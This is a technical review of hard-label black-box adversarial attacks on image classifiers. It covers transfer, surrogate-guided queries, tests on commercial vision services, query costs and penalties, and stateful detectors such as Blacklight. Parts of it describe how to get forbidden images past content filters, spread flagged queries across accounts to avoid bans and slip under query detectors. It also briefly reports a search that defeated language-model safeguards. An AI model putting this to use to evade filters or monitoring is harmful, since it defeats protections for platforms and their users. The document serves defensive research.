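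Perturbations built from fewer images still work, but less often. In Koga and Takemoto's tests on skin lesion images, perturbations built from 100 images fooled two networks on more than half of the new images and ResNet-50 on about 30 percent. With 500 images, all three rates were above 60 percent. HardBeat's success rate passed 50 percent on 12 class pairs with 10 images per pair, and on 25 pairs with 100 images per pair.

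Images from a different source are a harder case. Targeted YOQO and YOQT attacks don't need correct labels, so Willmott and colleagues could add pictures of handwritten letters to the digits when they attacked a digit classifier, but letters are very similar to digits. Co and colleagues' textures suggest that a perturbation can work without being fitted to any particular set of images, but their attacker still chose among patterns by testing them on ImageNet photographs. None of these experiments measured how much less effective a query-built perturbation would be if the attacker had only unrelated images, such as holiday snapshots for an attack on a skin-lesion classifier.

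## Transfer: do perturbations built from queries work on other models?

An attacker who has built a perturbation by sending thousands of queries to one classifier, model A, may want to use it on another, model B, without querying B. This differs from using a surrogate model to guide queries to B, which still requires access to B. Researchers have repeatedly shown that surrogates reduce the number of queries an attack needs, but they have rarely tested whether perturbations built from queries transfer to other models.

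### Cross-model tests

Wu and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of transfer. They used DUAttack, which builds striped universal perturbations from labels alone, on five ImageNet networks in turn. They added each perturbation to 10,000 new images and measured how often it fooled each of the five networks. All the perturbations had an L2 norm of about 4,000. The table shows the success rates in percent, with a row for each network queried and a column for each network tested.

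| Built on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 77.36 | 68.45 | 43.14 | 38.40 | 36.72 |
| VGG-19 | 69.69 | 65.10 | 40.50 | 36.31 | 38.89 |
| ResNet-50 | 63.16 | 55.85 | 40.93 | 32.87 | 32.33 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.74 | 56.64 | 37.93 | 32.82 | 32.33 |
| GoogLeNet | 62.85 | 57.28 | 35.63 | 30.00 | 34.63 |

These perturbations transferred well but show little sign of being fitted to the network that Wu and colleagues queried. The one built on ResNet-50 worked much better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 itself. On ResNet-101, the four perturbations built on other networks averaged 34.4 percent, slightly more than the one built on ResNet-101. The stripes seem to disrupt convolutional networks in general. The table has no results for stripes of the same size chosen without queries, so it is unclear how much the queries contributed.

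Even a perturbation built on VGG-16 with only 32 images transferred to some extent, fooling ResNet-50 on more than 30 percent of new images. Wu and colleagues also built a perturbation on a VGG-16 that labels several objects per photograph and tried it on YOLOv3, a network that locates objects. YOLOv3 made mistakes on 35 of 64 perturbed photographs, but without a count for the unaltered photographs, it is hard to say how many of these mistakes the perturbation caused.

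Yu and colleagues tested transfer on CIFAR-10 with Decision-BADGE, which turns the labels of a batch into a score. Perturbations built by querying convolutional networks fooled those networks 63.53 to 88.06 percent of the time and other convolutional networks more than 40 percent of the time. Perturbations built by querying one of the two transformers fooled the other more than 20 percent of the time, compared with 57.67 and 65.70 percent on the transformers that were queried.

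Perturbations transferred between a convolutional network and a transformer changed an average of only 10.9 percent of labels. Random noise of the same size changed between 7.02 and 24.11 percent, depending on the network, so these perturbations did about as well as noise. Yu and colleagues describe them as partially transferable, which is hard to reconcile with that baseline.

Perturbations built for a single image can transfer much worse. Wu and colleagues built perturbations on VGG-16 with SimBA, a score-based query attack, and tested them on ResNet-50. SimBA succeeded on 94.70 percent of ImageNet images on VGG-16, but only 2.74 percent of its perturbations worked on ResNet-50. PGD, a white-box attack that follows the gradient in many small steps, had success rates of 96.10 percent on VGG-16 and 39.74 percent on ResNet-50, with slightly smaller perturbations. Much of the difference is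 probably because SimBA normally stops as soon as the label changes, while PGD continues until it reaches its size limit.

Large perturbations can also inflate transfer rates. On CIFAR-10, DUAttack's success rate was 91.97 percent on VGG-16 and 90.35 percent on ResNet-50, with a perturbation norm of about 13. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that norm means a typical change of 61 levels out of 255, which is easy to see. With a norm of 3.28, or about 15 levels, the success rate on ResNet-50 fell to 53.26 percent.

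White-box universal perturbations often transfer well. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) reports an error rate of 61.2 percent on ResNet-101 for perturbations made with full access to VGG-19, only 5.4 points lower than on VGG-19. Such results are not evidence about query-built perturbations, because an attacker who sees only labels can't average exact gradient directions over thousands of images as a white-box attacker can, and has to find a direction by trial and error in a much more restricted search.

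The results from Wu and colleagues show that white-box transfer rates can overestimate or underestimate how well perturbations built from queries transfer. SimBA transferred far less than the white-box attack PGD, but DUAttack's perturbation for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 on 43.14 percent of images, compared with 28.25 percent for the white-box procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues at about the same norm.

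### The distance between two models' boundaries

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) explains that a perturbation transfers to B only if the original and perturbed images lie on different sides of one of B's boundaries. Suppose that, in some direction, A's boundary is 1 unit from an image and B's is 1.2 units away. A perturbation of 1.01 units fools only A, while one of 1.5 units fools both. Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation find the smaller one, which fails to transfer. They also choose directions in which A's boundary is unusually close, so B's is likely to be farther away.

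In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured these distances on handwritten digits. For each image, they used one neural network's gradient to choose a direction, then measured how far they had to move along it to change the label on that network and on a second one. The first network's boundary was 1.64 units away on average, and the two boundaries were 0.32 units apart. Lengthening a minimal perturbation by about 20 percent would therefore typically fool both networks. When the second network had been adversarially trained, the gap was 0.63, so the perturbation had to be about 38 percent longer.

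The boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack, such as the direction from one digit to the nearest digit of another class. This held for different kinds of model, including a linear classifier and a neural network. If models trained on the same task generally have similar boundaries, a perturbation found from labels should transfer too, if it is long enough.

Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many adversarial directions two models share. For two fully connected networks, an average of 44 mutually perpendicular perturbations of norm 5 fooled the first network, and 25 of these also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15 fooled both, but random mixtures of the perturbations, also of norm 5, fooled the second network 63 percent of the time. An attacker who can't compute gradients therefore doesn't have to find one exact direction.

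Perturbations may not transfer even between two vulnerable models. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits to create a task on which perturbations failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier, although an attacker could fool either one directly.

The decision boundaries of different ImageNet networks can be much farther apart than those of digit classifiers. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the ImageNet boundaries align very well, based on a plot of a two-dimensional slice through the input space. But one axis of the slice was a direction computed to fool all but one of the networks at once, so some alignment was expected.

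*How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) is a broader comparison, covering 48 ImageNet networks. For each of 100 images, they used a white-box attack on one network to choose a direction, then measured how far the image had to move in that direction to fool a second network. This makes transfer look easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to guess the distance or find it by sending the second network a few queries.

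They compared these distances with the smallest perturbations that three label-only attacks found with 2,000 queries each. On CoaT-Lite Small, a transformer, the label-only attacks needed a typical change of 9.7 levels per pixel value to succeed on half of the images, while white-box attacks needed 0.19. An attacker who borrowed a direction from a randomly chosen network would do worse than the label-only attacks almost half the time.

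The average over all the networks was also worse than for the label-only attacks. Choosing the best source network for each target gave better results than the label-only attacks, but still closer to theirs than to those of white-box attacks. Networks with similar designs usually made better sources. Maho and colleagues propose using a few queries to the target to estimate which available network resembles it most.

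An attacker can also modify the surrogate to improve transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Decision Boundary Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) links stronger transfer to what it calls local flatness, which depends on both the images and the model's parameters. The method uses gradient descent to adjust a surrogate's parameters and make it flatter before the attack. The paper reports that this improved every attack tested. Someone who can only query model A can't use this method because they can't change A's parameters.

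### Using a surrogate to guide queries

A surrogate's gradient is useful even when it is inaccurate, because estimating a boundary's direction from labels takes many queries. Suppose that, for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the normal to the target's boundary, so it is about 84 degrees off. By the flat-boundary formula for HopSkipJump, an equally good estimate from labels takes about 2,400 probes. The attacker gets the surrogate's gradient without querying the target and can then use queries to correct it.

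The SQBA attack from Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, combines a surrogate model's gradients with queries to the target. It starts with the direction of the surrogate's gradient at the original image, then uses binary search on the target to find a boundary point. To improve on that point, it computes the surrogate's gradient at several places between the original image and an image that fools the surrogate. It tries each gradient as a step and keeps the one that leads to the smallest perturbation that still fools the target. When these steps stop helping, SQBA switches to HopSkipJump's method of estimating the boundary's normal from random probes, but starts with a tenth as many probes.

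The table gives success rates for SQBA with its better surrogate and for HopSkipJump, which uses no surrogate. Park and colleagues used one surrogate for each adversarially trained network and did not report results for these networks at 100 queries. An attack counts as successful if the L2 norm of the perturbation is at most 10 percent of the image's norm. This limit is more than twice the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set for universal perturbations.

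| Target | SQBA, 100 queries | SQBA, 1,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 38.4% | 82.0% | 60.5% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 72.0% | 97.6% | 85.6% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.5% | 80.9% | 40.8% |
| EfficientNet-b3, ImageNet | 33.8% | 55.2% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | not reported | 22.5% | 22.1% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | not reported | 31.9% | 27.6% |

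On both ImageNet networks, SQBA did better with 100 queries than HopSkipJump did with 1,000. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it needed about half as many queries, reaching 66.1 percent after 500. Most of SQBA's success on VGG-16 came within the first 100 queries, so it was probably due mainly to the initial guess from the surrogate. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, where the surrogate was an ordinary network, SQBA had almost no advantage.

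A surrogate can also mislead the attack, so the attacker must decide how much weight to give it. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, criticise SQBA and similar attacks for setting this weight by rule of thumb. They add the surrogate's gradient to the random directions that Sign-OPT tests. In the simpler of their two attacks, the gradient gets a weight of +1 or −1, like each random direction.

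Giving all the directions equal weight wastes a good surrogate. For the same image size, suppose a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 is tested alongside 199 random directions. By the formula that Ma and colleagues derive, the combined estimate has an expected cosine of about 0.036, which is better than the 0.029 from 200 random directions but much worse than using the surrogate's gradient alone. With the best weights, the cosine would be slightly above 0.10. Ma and colleagues' other attack, Prior-OPT, therefore uses a few more queries to weight each surrogate by how well it matches the target. It can combine several surrogates, and they report that their approach beat 11 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

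With two surrogates, the later PARS-OPT attack did almost as well on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries as ARS-OPT, its counterpart without surrogates, did after 10,000.

Surrogates helped less in targeted attacks, where PARS-OPT did worse than a version of ARS-OPT that searched fewer dimensions and used no surrogate. One difficulty is that two models may arrange their classes differently, so a direction that leads to the class "panpipe" on the target may lead to another class on the surrogate, or to none. Ma and colleagues handle this by choosing a substitute class on the surrogate before they compute its gradient.

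### Hidden knowledge of the target's data

Most researchers who study transfer train the surrogate and the target on the same images and classes. An attacker facing a private model may know neither. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, measured how much sharing images and classes inflates transfer scores.

They collected about 2 million photographs from services such as Flickr and Google's image search, then trained surrogates on 2, 14 or 25 classes, with about 1,000 training images per class. They then trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into perturbations, to fool several surrogates at once. The generator doesn't take the image under attack as input, so each of its perturbations is universal. They applied the perturbations to a ResNet-50, a VGG-13 and a MobileNet-V2 trained on ImageNet. For comparison,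 they repeated the attack using surrogates trained on ImageNet itself, with all 1,000 classes.

The table gives the average drop in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points. Every set of surrogates also included a MobileNet-V3 and a DenseNet-121.

| Other surrogates | Same data and classes as target | Collected photographs, 25 classes | Collected photographs, 14 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.80 | 53.89 | 40.33 |
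| VGG-11, VGG-16 | 67.50 | 57.13 | 54.71 |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 71.93 | 58.11 | 61.02 |

Knowing the data and classes added 4 to 14 points over the 25-class surrogates and 11 to 17 points over the 14-class ones. With two-class surrogates, the first set reached only 33.63, a gap of 24 points. Universal perturbations therefore still transferred without this knowledge, but noticeably less well.

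The comparison changes both the training images and the number of classes, so it can't show how much each matters. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that surrogates with more classes generally give better transfer, but the last row of the table shows a small difference in the opposite direction. The collected photographs also resemble ImageNet, because the researchers searched for them using ImageNet's class names. The gap could be larger for a target trained on quite different images, such as medical scans.

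These attacks had white-box access to the surrogates and sent the targets no queries, so the results are not direct evidence about whether perturbations built from queries transfer, though they are relevant to how many queries a surrogate can save. Park and colleagues, for example, used surrogates trained on the same datasets as their targets, and an attacker without that data should expect to save fewer queries.

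Jalwana and colleagues then let the attacker query the target to make the surrogate more like it. The most informative images lie close to the target's decision boundary, where the surrogate is most likely to get the label wrong. The attacker can produce such images by mixing two photographs from different classes in varying proportions, and then query the target for their labels. With 100,000 mixtures per class, this raised the average fooling rate by about 3.5 percent over the attack without queries.

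Mixed photographs look unnatural, so Jalwana and colleagues also tried changing an image gradually towards another class by following the gradient of an adversarially trained network. A binary search on the size of the change, with at most about six steps, finds two similar images that the target labels differently. This raised the fooling rate by 5.1 percent over the attack without queries, using 10,000 images per class, which they count as a tenfold reduction in queries. The reduction is smaller if the 10,000 images exclude those labelled during the search.

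Either method requires many labels for such a small gain. The experiment used two-class surrogates, so even 10,000 images per class requires at least 20,000 labels, as many as Rahmati and colleagues allowed for a complete attack on one image. But the attacker keeps the improved surrogate, so the labels remain useful for many later images.

### Adversarially trained targets

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested whether black-box attacks that work on ordinary ImageNet networks also work on adversarially trained ones. They set an L-infinity limit of 4/255, compared with 10/255 in many experiments on universal perturbations. The table shows success rates for some of the attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and Swin-L, a large transformer with stronger adversarial training. All the surrogates were ordinary networks.

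| Attack | What the attacker uses | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Hardened ResNet-50 | Hardened Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | one surrogate | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | ten surrogates and queries | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | four surrogates and queries | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Square | queries with scores | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| SignFlip | queries with labels | below 40% | 4.3% | 1.7% |

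The three attacks with surrogates did best on the ordinary network but worse than both query-only attacks on the hardened networks, so an ordinary surrogate seems to be a poor guide to a hardened target. On Swin-L, a white-box attack still succeeded on 26 percent of images, three times the rate of the best black-box attack in the table. The black-box attacks therefore miss many errors that exist within the size limit.

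The same experiments show how much the size of universal perturbations affects how well they transfer. A white-box universal perturbation made on an ordinary Wide ResNet fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on only 7.11 percent of images. The GoogLeNet perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with a limit of 10 levels, fooled each of five other networks on at least 39 percent.

Attackers can also use hardened networks as surrogates, which raised success rates against hardened targets by about 6.4 percentage points on average. The success rate of BASES on Swin-L rose from 1.26 to 12.55 percent, overtaking the Square attack. That was a favourable test, because one of the added surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller version of the target from the same researchers.

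Against the ordinary ResNet-50, hardened surrogates lowered attack success rates by an average of 35 percentage points, and the rate for BASES fell from 81.08 to 17.94 percent. The attacker therefore needs some idea of how the target was trained. One defence that combined a hardened network with an ordinary one ranked second against white-box attacks, but several black-box attacks fooled it more often than networks with much simpler adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network resembles the attackers' surrogates closely enough for perturbations to transfer.

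## Deployed services: test results, query costs and detection

Nearly all the targets discussed so far were networks that researchers ran on their own computers. A commercial service charges for queries, limits how quickly a customer can send them, and may close an account that looks suspicious. It usually accepts only ordinary image files, and its owner can replace the model or add a defence without notice. Researchers have run label-only attacks on such services since 2016, but most tests on photographs used only a handful of images.

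### Tests on commercial image services

Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack, the random walk along the boundary, on two models sold by Clarifai, one that recognised more than 500 brands and another that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. They cropped photographs to 100 by 100 pixels and counted an attack as successful if the model named a different brand or person, or none. They showed five altered images for each model but gave no success rate or query counts.

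The Clarifai models were harder to attack than ImageNet networks such as VGG-19. For a few images, including ones with the Shell and SAP logos, the perturbations were about as small as on VGG-19. Most were far larger, typically changing pixel values by 8 to 25 levels out of 255, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) introduced qFool in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*. The attack estimates the boundary's normal from random probes, then searches from the original image in that direction. They tested it on Google Cloud Vision, which returns several tags for each image, and used only the top tag. The top tag for a photograph of a dog changed from "dog like mammal" to "hair" after 1,500 queries, and the top tag for a photograph of a flag changed to "sky" after 500. The typical change per pixel value was about 2 levels for the dog and less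 than half a level for the flag.

These errors are weak because both new tags may be true. A dog has hair, and a flag is often photographed against the sky. An application that read all the tags might still have found the dog. Liu and colleagues showed only these two images and gave no success rate.

The largest of these comparisons is in *Transferability of White-box Perturbations* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024). Its Dispersed Sampling Attack (DSA) makes perturbations on surrogate models and queries the target to find one that also fools it. In each round, DSA adds random noise to the original image, uses full access to one surrogate to attack the noisy version, and sends the result to the target. It keeps the smallest perturbation that works and increasingly favours the surrogates that produced successes. If no perturbation is small enough, DSA switches to SurFree, which searches the target's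 boundary without a surrogate.

Shen and colleagues tested DSA and five other attacks, all with access to the same four ImageNet surrogates, on image services from Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure), Baidu and Tencent. They used 20 ImageNet photographs for each service and allowed 1,000 queries per photograph. An attack had to change the broad category that the service returned. Each test limited either the typical change per pixel value to 8 levels (L2) or the maximum change to 16 levels (L-infinity). The table shows DSA's results and the success rate of the best other attack in each test.

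| Service | DSA, L2 | Average queries | Best other, L2 | DSA, L-infinity | Average queries | Best other, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 90% | 171 | 45% | 70% | 335 | 50% |
| Azure | 90% | 133 | 70% | 90% | 133 | 70% |
| Baidu | 90% | 139 | 65% | 85% | 168 | 65% |
| Tencent | 100% | 30 | 80% | 90% | 108 | 70% |

The averages count each failed attack as 1,000 queries. Without the failures, they range from 9 to 79 queries, depending on the service and the norm. DSA uses perturbations from the surrogates for its first 400 queries, so most successful attacks must have ended before DSA began to search the target's boundary. The test is therefore better evidence for transfer, helped by feedback from the target, than for boundary search.

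An experiment on Inception-ResNet-v2, an ImageNet network, supports this reading. A single perturbation made on surrogates, with no feedback, fooled the network on 76.6 percent of images. DSA reached 99.1 percent with an average of 91 queries. When the researchers removed the surrogate stage and only searched the target's boundary, the success rate fell to 78.0 percent and the average rose to 2,059 queries.

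### What the tests leave open

With 20 photographs, each one accounts for 5 percentage points of the success rate. An attack that succeeds on 18 of 20 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. DSA's lead over the other attacks on AWS under the L2 limit is probably real, but the differences between services could easily be due to chance.

The results also describe the services as they were when tested, and a new model can change the results considerably. Shen and colleagues ran DSA on several newer networks, with up to 4,000 queries per image and the same four surrogates, all older convolutional designs. Under the L-infinity limit, DSA succeeded on 85.4 percent of images on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, but on only 35.6 percent on Swin v2, a transformer. A service that has since replaced a convolutional network with a transformer might be much harder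 to attack with those surrogates.

Nobody outside the companies knows what defences the services used. An attack might fail because the model is robust, because a filter altered the image before classification, or by chance. A successful attack may still have been noticed, because the service could have recorded the queries without acting on them. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, note that earlier label-only attacks on real systems targeted services that offer open query access and do not appear to monitor queries for inappropriate content.

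The tests on photographs also used a separate perturbation for each image and each service. They don't show whether a perturbation found on one service would work on another, or on a photograph the attacker had never sent.

### Price and time

The number of queries determines how much an attack costs and how long it takes. Shen and colleagues, citing pages they consulted in 2023, reported that typical services charged $0.30 to $1.50 per thousand requests and allowed 120 to 1,800 requests per minute. At those prices, DSA's average of 171 queries per photograph on AWS would cost about 5 to 26 cents, and all 20 photographs would cost about $1 to $5.

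The table applies the same prices and limits to attacks from earlier sections, ignoring discounts and assuming a single account. Researchers ran all of these attacks except DSA on their own networks, so the figures show only what the same number of queries would cost on a service.

| Attack | Queries | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, one image on AWS | 171 | $0.05 to $0.26 | 6 seconds to 1.4 minutes |
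| A typical label-only test, one image | 10,000 | $3 to $15 | 6 minutes to 1.4 hours |
| YOQO, one universal perturbation | 40,000 | $12 to $60 | 22 minutes to 5.6 hours |
| Boundary Attack, full convergence on one image | 1.2 million | $360 to $1,800 | 11 hours to 7 days |
| Decision-BADGE, one universal perturbation | 80 million | $24,000 to $120,000 | 1 to 15 months |
| Recovery of LeNet-5's convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | $630,000 to $3.2 million | 2 to 33 years |

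Price is no longer much of an obstacle to attacks on single images. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the use of only three to five images in some earlier tests to the cost of queries. Cost no longer justifies such small tests, since an attack as efficient as DSA could cover 500 images for about $130 at the highest price in the table. For the most expensive attacks, the rate limit is as serious a problem as the price. An attacker can get around it by using several accounts, but then has to create and maintain them.

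Some attacks also involve long waits for answers. Each step of the Boundary Attack depends on the previous answer, so the attack needs about 500 rounds to make 10,000 queries. Liu and colleagues designed qFool to send large batches of independent probes, so it needs only about three rounds. At half a second per round, the waiting takes about four minutes for the Boundary Attack and less than two seconds for qFool. The rate limit still applies to both, and even at 1,800 requests per minute, 10,000 queries take more than five minutes.

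### Queries that are themselves flagged

Using the same price for every query is roughly accurate for a service that sells image labels, but not for a filter that looks for forbidden content. Someone trying to get a forbidden image past such a filter risks a penalty each time the filter recognises a version of it. Debenedetti and colleagues call the queries that the filter catches flagged queries and argue that researchers should count them separately.

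They measured six attacks on a ResNet-50, using 500 ImageNet images. ImageNet has no forbidden class, so they treated each image's original class as forbidden and counted a query as flagged if the network returned that class. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median L2 norm of 10 or a median L-infinity norm of 8 levels.

| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
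|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | L-infinity | 328 | 244 | 74% |

An efficient search gets the original class back on about half of its queries, because a label is most informative when both outcomes are equally likely. The Boundary Attack and RayS get it back more often because most of the steps or sign patterns they try fail.

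An attack can therefore use few queries in total and still have many of them flagged. The Boundary Attack used fewer than half as many queries as OPT but had 77 percent as many flagged. RayS used only 328 queries, but 244 of them were flagged. An attacker who expected half to be flagged would have planned for 164.

The researchers also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images. To avoid collecting explicit material, they used 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had labelled as unsafe with high confidence. The detector rated each image from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as flagged. RayS reached a median perturbation of 32 levels after 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. A variant designed to avoid flagged queries needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged.

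To compare the two, Debenedetti and colleagues add up the costs:

cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × penalty)

With a basic cost of 1 and a penalty of 1,000, the total cost is 172,225 for RayS and 79,311 for the variant. The variant's cost is less than half that of RayS, even though it makes more queries in total, which is the usual measure. With no penalty, RayS has the lower cost.

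The perturbations were noticeable, and four times as large as those RayS found on the ResNet-50 with a similar number of queries. The researchers think this is because the service accepts only ordinary image files, so RayS can't detect an improvement smaller than one step in pixel value.

They estimated the penalty from social networks' published rules in 2023. Facebook stopped users from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed them to upload 1,000 photographs to a single album. The researchers conclude that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as about 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. If each account lasts seven flagged queries, RayS would use up 25 accounts on one image and the variant 12. At 2023 prices, the 225 queries themselves would cost at most 34 cents.

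Under the same rule, HopSkipJump's 953 flagged queries would use up 137 accounts for one image. Variants of the L2 attacks can reduce the number of flagged queries, but the most cautious ones made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that L2 attacks are practical against a service that enforces such rules.

An attacker who builds the perturbation entirely on a surrogate sends no flagged queries while doing so, but the perturbation may fail on the target. Training the surrogate on the target's answers means sending flagged queries again, because the attacker needs labels for forbidden images as well as permitted ones.

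Researchers' tests can leave out penalties such as account bans. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a search that used accounts exempt from bans and relied only on whether each query was blocked. Against two deployed language-model safeguards, the search found inputs that also worked on unseen requests, after about 660,000 queries for one safeguard and 800,000 for the other.

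### Detecting similar queries

A service can also look for signs of an attack in the queries it receives, even if every image is permitted. A label-only attack on one photograph sends thousands of slightly different copies of it, which ordinary customers rarely do. Stateful detection records past queries and looks for patterns like this.

Comparing whole images is too slow. A six-core server took 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet photograph with a million stored ones. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) solved this by giving each query a compact fingerprint.

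Blacklight first rounds the pixel values to coarse steps to remove very small changes. It then puts the values in one row and takes every run of, for example, 20 neighbouring values. A 32 by 32 pixel image in three colours has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 overlapping runs. Blacklight converts each run into a hash, a code that is the same for identical runs but doesn't reveal the pixel values, and keeps the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint. It uses a secret random value in calculating every hash, so an attacker can't calculate the fingerprint in advance.

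Next, Blacklight compares the new fingerprint with the stored ones. If the new fingerprint shares more than 25 of its 50 codes with any stored one, Blacklight treats the query as part of an attack, and the service can reject it. If a small perturbation alters a tenth of the runs in an image, the fingerprints of the original and perturbed images will typically still share more than 40 codes, while those of two unrelated photographs usually share very few.

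Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four sets of images. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. It detected HopSkipJump after an average of 6 or 7 queries, and the Boundary Attack after 19 to 48. At the standard threshold, fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary test images set off a false alarm.

If an attacker can open another account and continue after being detected, the service also has to recognise most of the later queries. Blacklight flagged at least 95 percent of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack, where it flagged between 62 and 95 percent. When the service rejected all flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. An earlier detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner cleared its records after each detection and flagged fewer than 2 percent of the queries. On CIFAR-10, between 78 and 100 percent of the attacks eventually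 succeeded against it.

Blacklight also has to delete old fingerprints periodically, perhaps once a day. An attacker could stop after each rejection and wait for the next deletion, but Li and colleagues calculated that even the fastest of the five attacks would then take about three years on a CIFAR-10 image.

### False alarms

The false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent was measured on collections of unrelated photographs. Real customers may send many similar images, such as frames from a security camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* tested Blacklight on a mixture of 5,000 ordinary images, 2,000 camera frames and the first 50 queries from each attack in a set. It compared the results with those of a new detector that adds a second check.

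The new detector groups similar queries, using a looser test than Blacklight's, then tracks how the probability of the first image's class changes from query to query. Camera frames are also similar to each other, but their probabilities should vary independently. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities tend to follow a trend. If a statistical test finds such a pattern in a group of at least 15 queries, the detector flags the whole group. The service can run this check even if it returns only labels, because it has access to its own model's probabilities.

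The table gives averages over five attacks. The researchers chose the settings for the tuned version of Blacklight to maximise its accuracy on these images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack queries detected | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, attack queries detected | ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
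| New detector (2026) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera frames. The new detector's false alarms on ImageNet came from photographs with similar backgrounds. The paper describes its false-alarm rate inconsistently. In one place the rate refers to harmless queries that the detector flags, and in another it is the share of flagged queries that were harmless. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the detectors than for predicting how many customers a service would turn away.

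Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many people. At a million harmless queries a day, a rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 wrongly rejected queries, and a rate of 6 percent means 60,000. This is one reason Li and colleagues recommend rejecting individual queries instead of banning accounts. Customers can try another image after a rejected query but may not come back after a ban.

Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more innocent customers. In a test of the new detector's second check on groups of 15 queries, the loosest setting that gave no false alarms found 73 percent of the attacks. A looser setting found all of them but wrongly flagged 2 percent of the harmless groups, and a still looser one flagged 5 percent. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes this trade-off as fundamental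 to stateful defences and notes that designers usually settle it by choosing thresholds by hand.

Very short attacks can also succeed before a detector identifies them. The new detector took about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. In Shen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, DSA succeeded on every image with an average of fewer than four queries, whether or not Blacklight was protecting the network. On the commercial services, its successful attacks averaged between 9 and 79 queries, so many would probably have ended before the new detector raised an alarm. Three of the other attacks that use surrogates needed between 121 and 1,462 queries without a defence, and never succeeded against Blacklight under the L2 limit.

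*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that attackers who adapt to a particular detector have also defeated some of these defences, including Blacklight.

### Different images and different accounts

Detectors such as Blacklight rely on the attacker returning to the same image, so YOQO, which queries each image only once, gives them almost nothing to match. All the images in a batch carry the same candidate perturbation, but the service can't simply subtract the original photographs to reveal it, because it doesn't have them.

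Queries from most attacks that build universal perturbations are easier to link to one another. Decision-BADGE sent about 1,600 versions of each training image, and DUAttack may query each of its images 2,000 times. Interleaving the queries for hundreds of images doesn't hide the similar ones from a detector that compares every query with all earlier ones. Even YOQT, which queries each image twice, produces pairs of near-copies. To avoid such pairs, an attacker needs a new image for every query, or 80 million images for 80 million queries.

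Using different images also doesn't reduce the number of flagged queries. Suppose someone used YOQO to build a universal perturbation against a content filter as easy to fool as ResNet-50. The finished perturbation fails on about a third of images, and the candidates tested earlier would mostly do worse, so at least 13,000 of the 40,000 queries would be flagged. At seven flagged queries per account, the attacker would need more than 1,800 accounts, as well as 40,000 forbidden images. Counting violations could expose an attack that a search for similar images misses.

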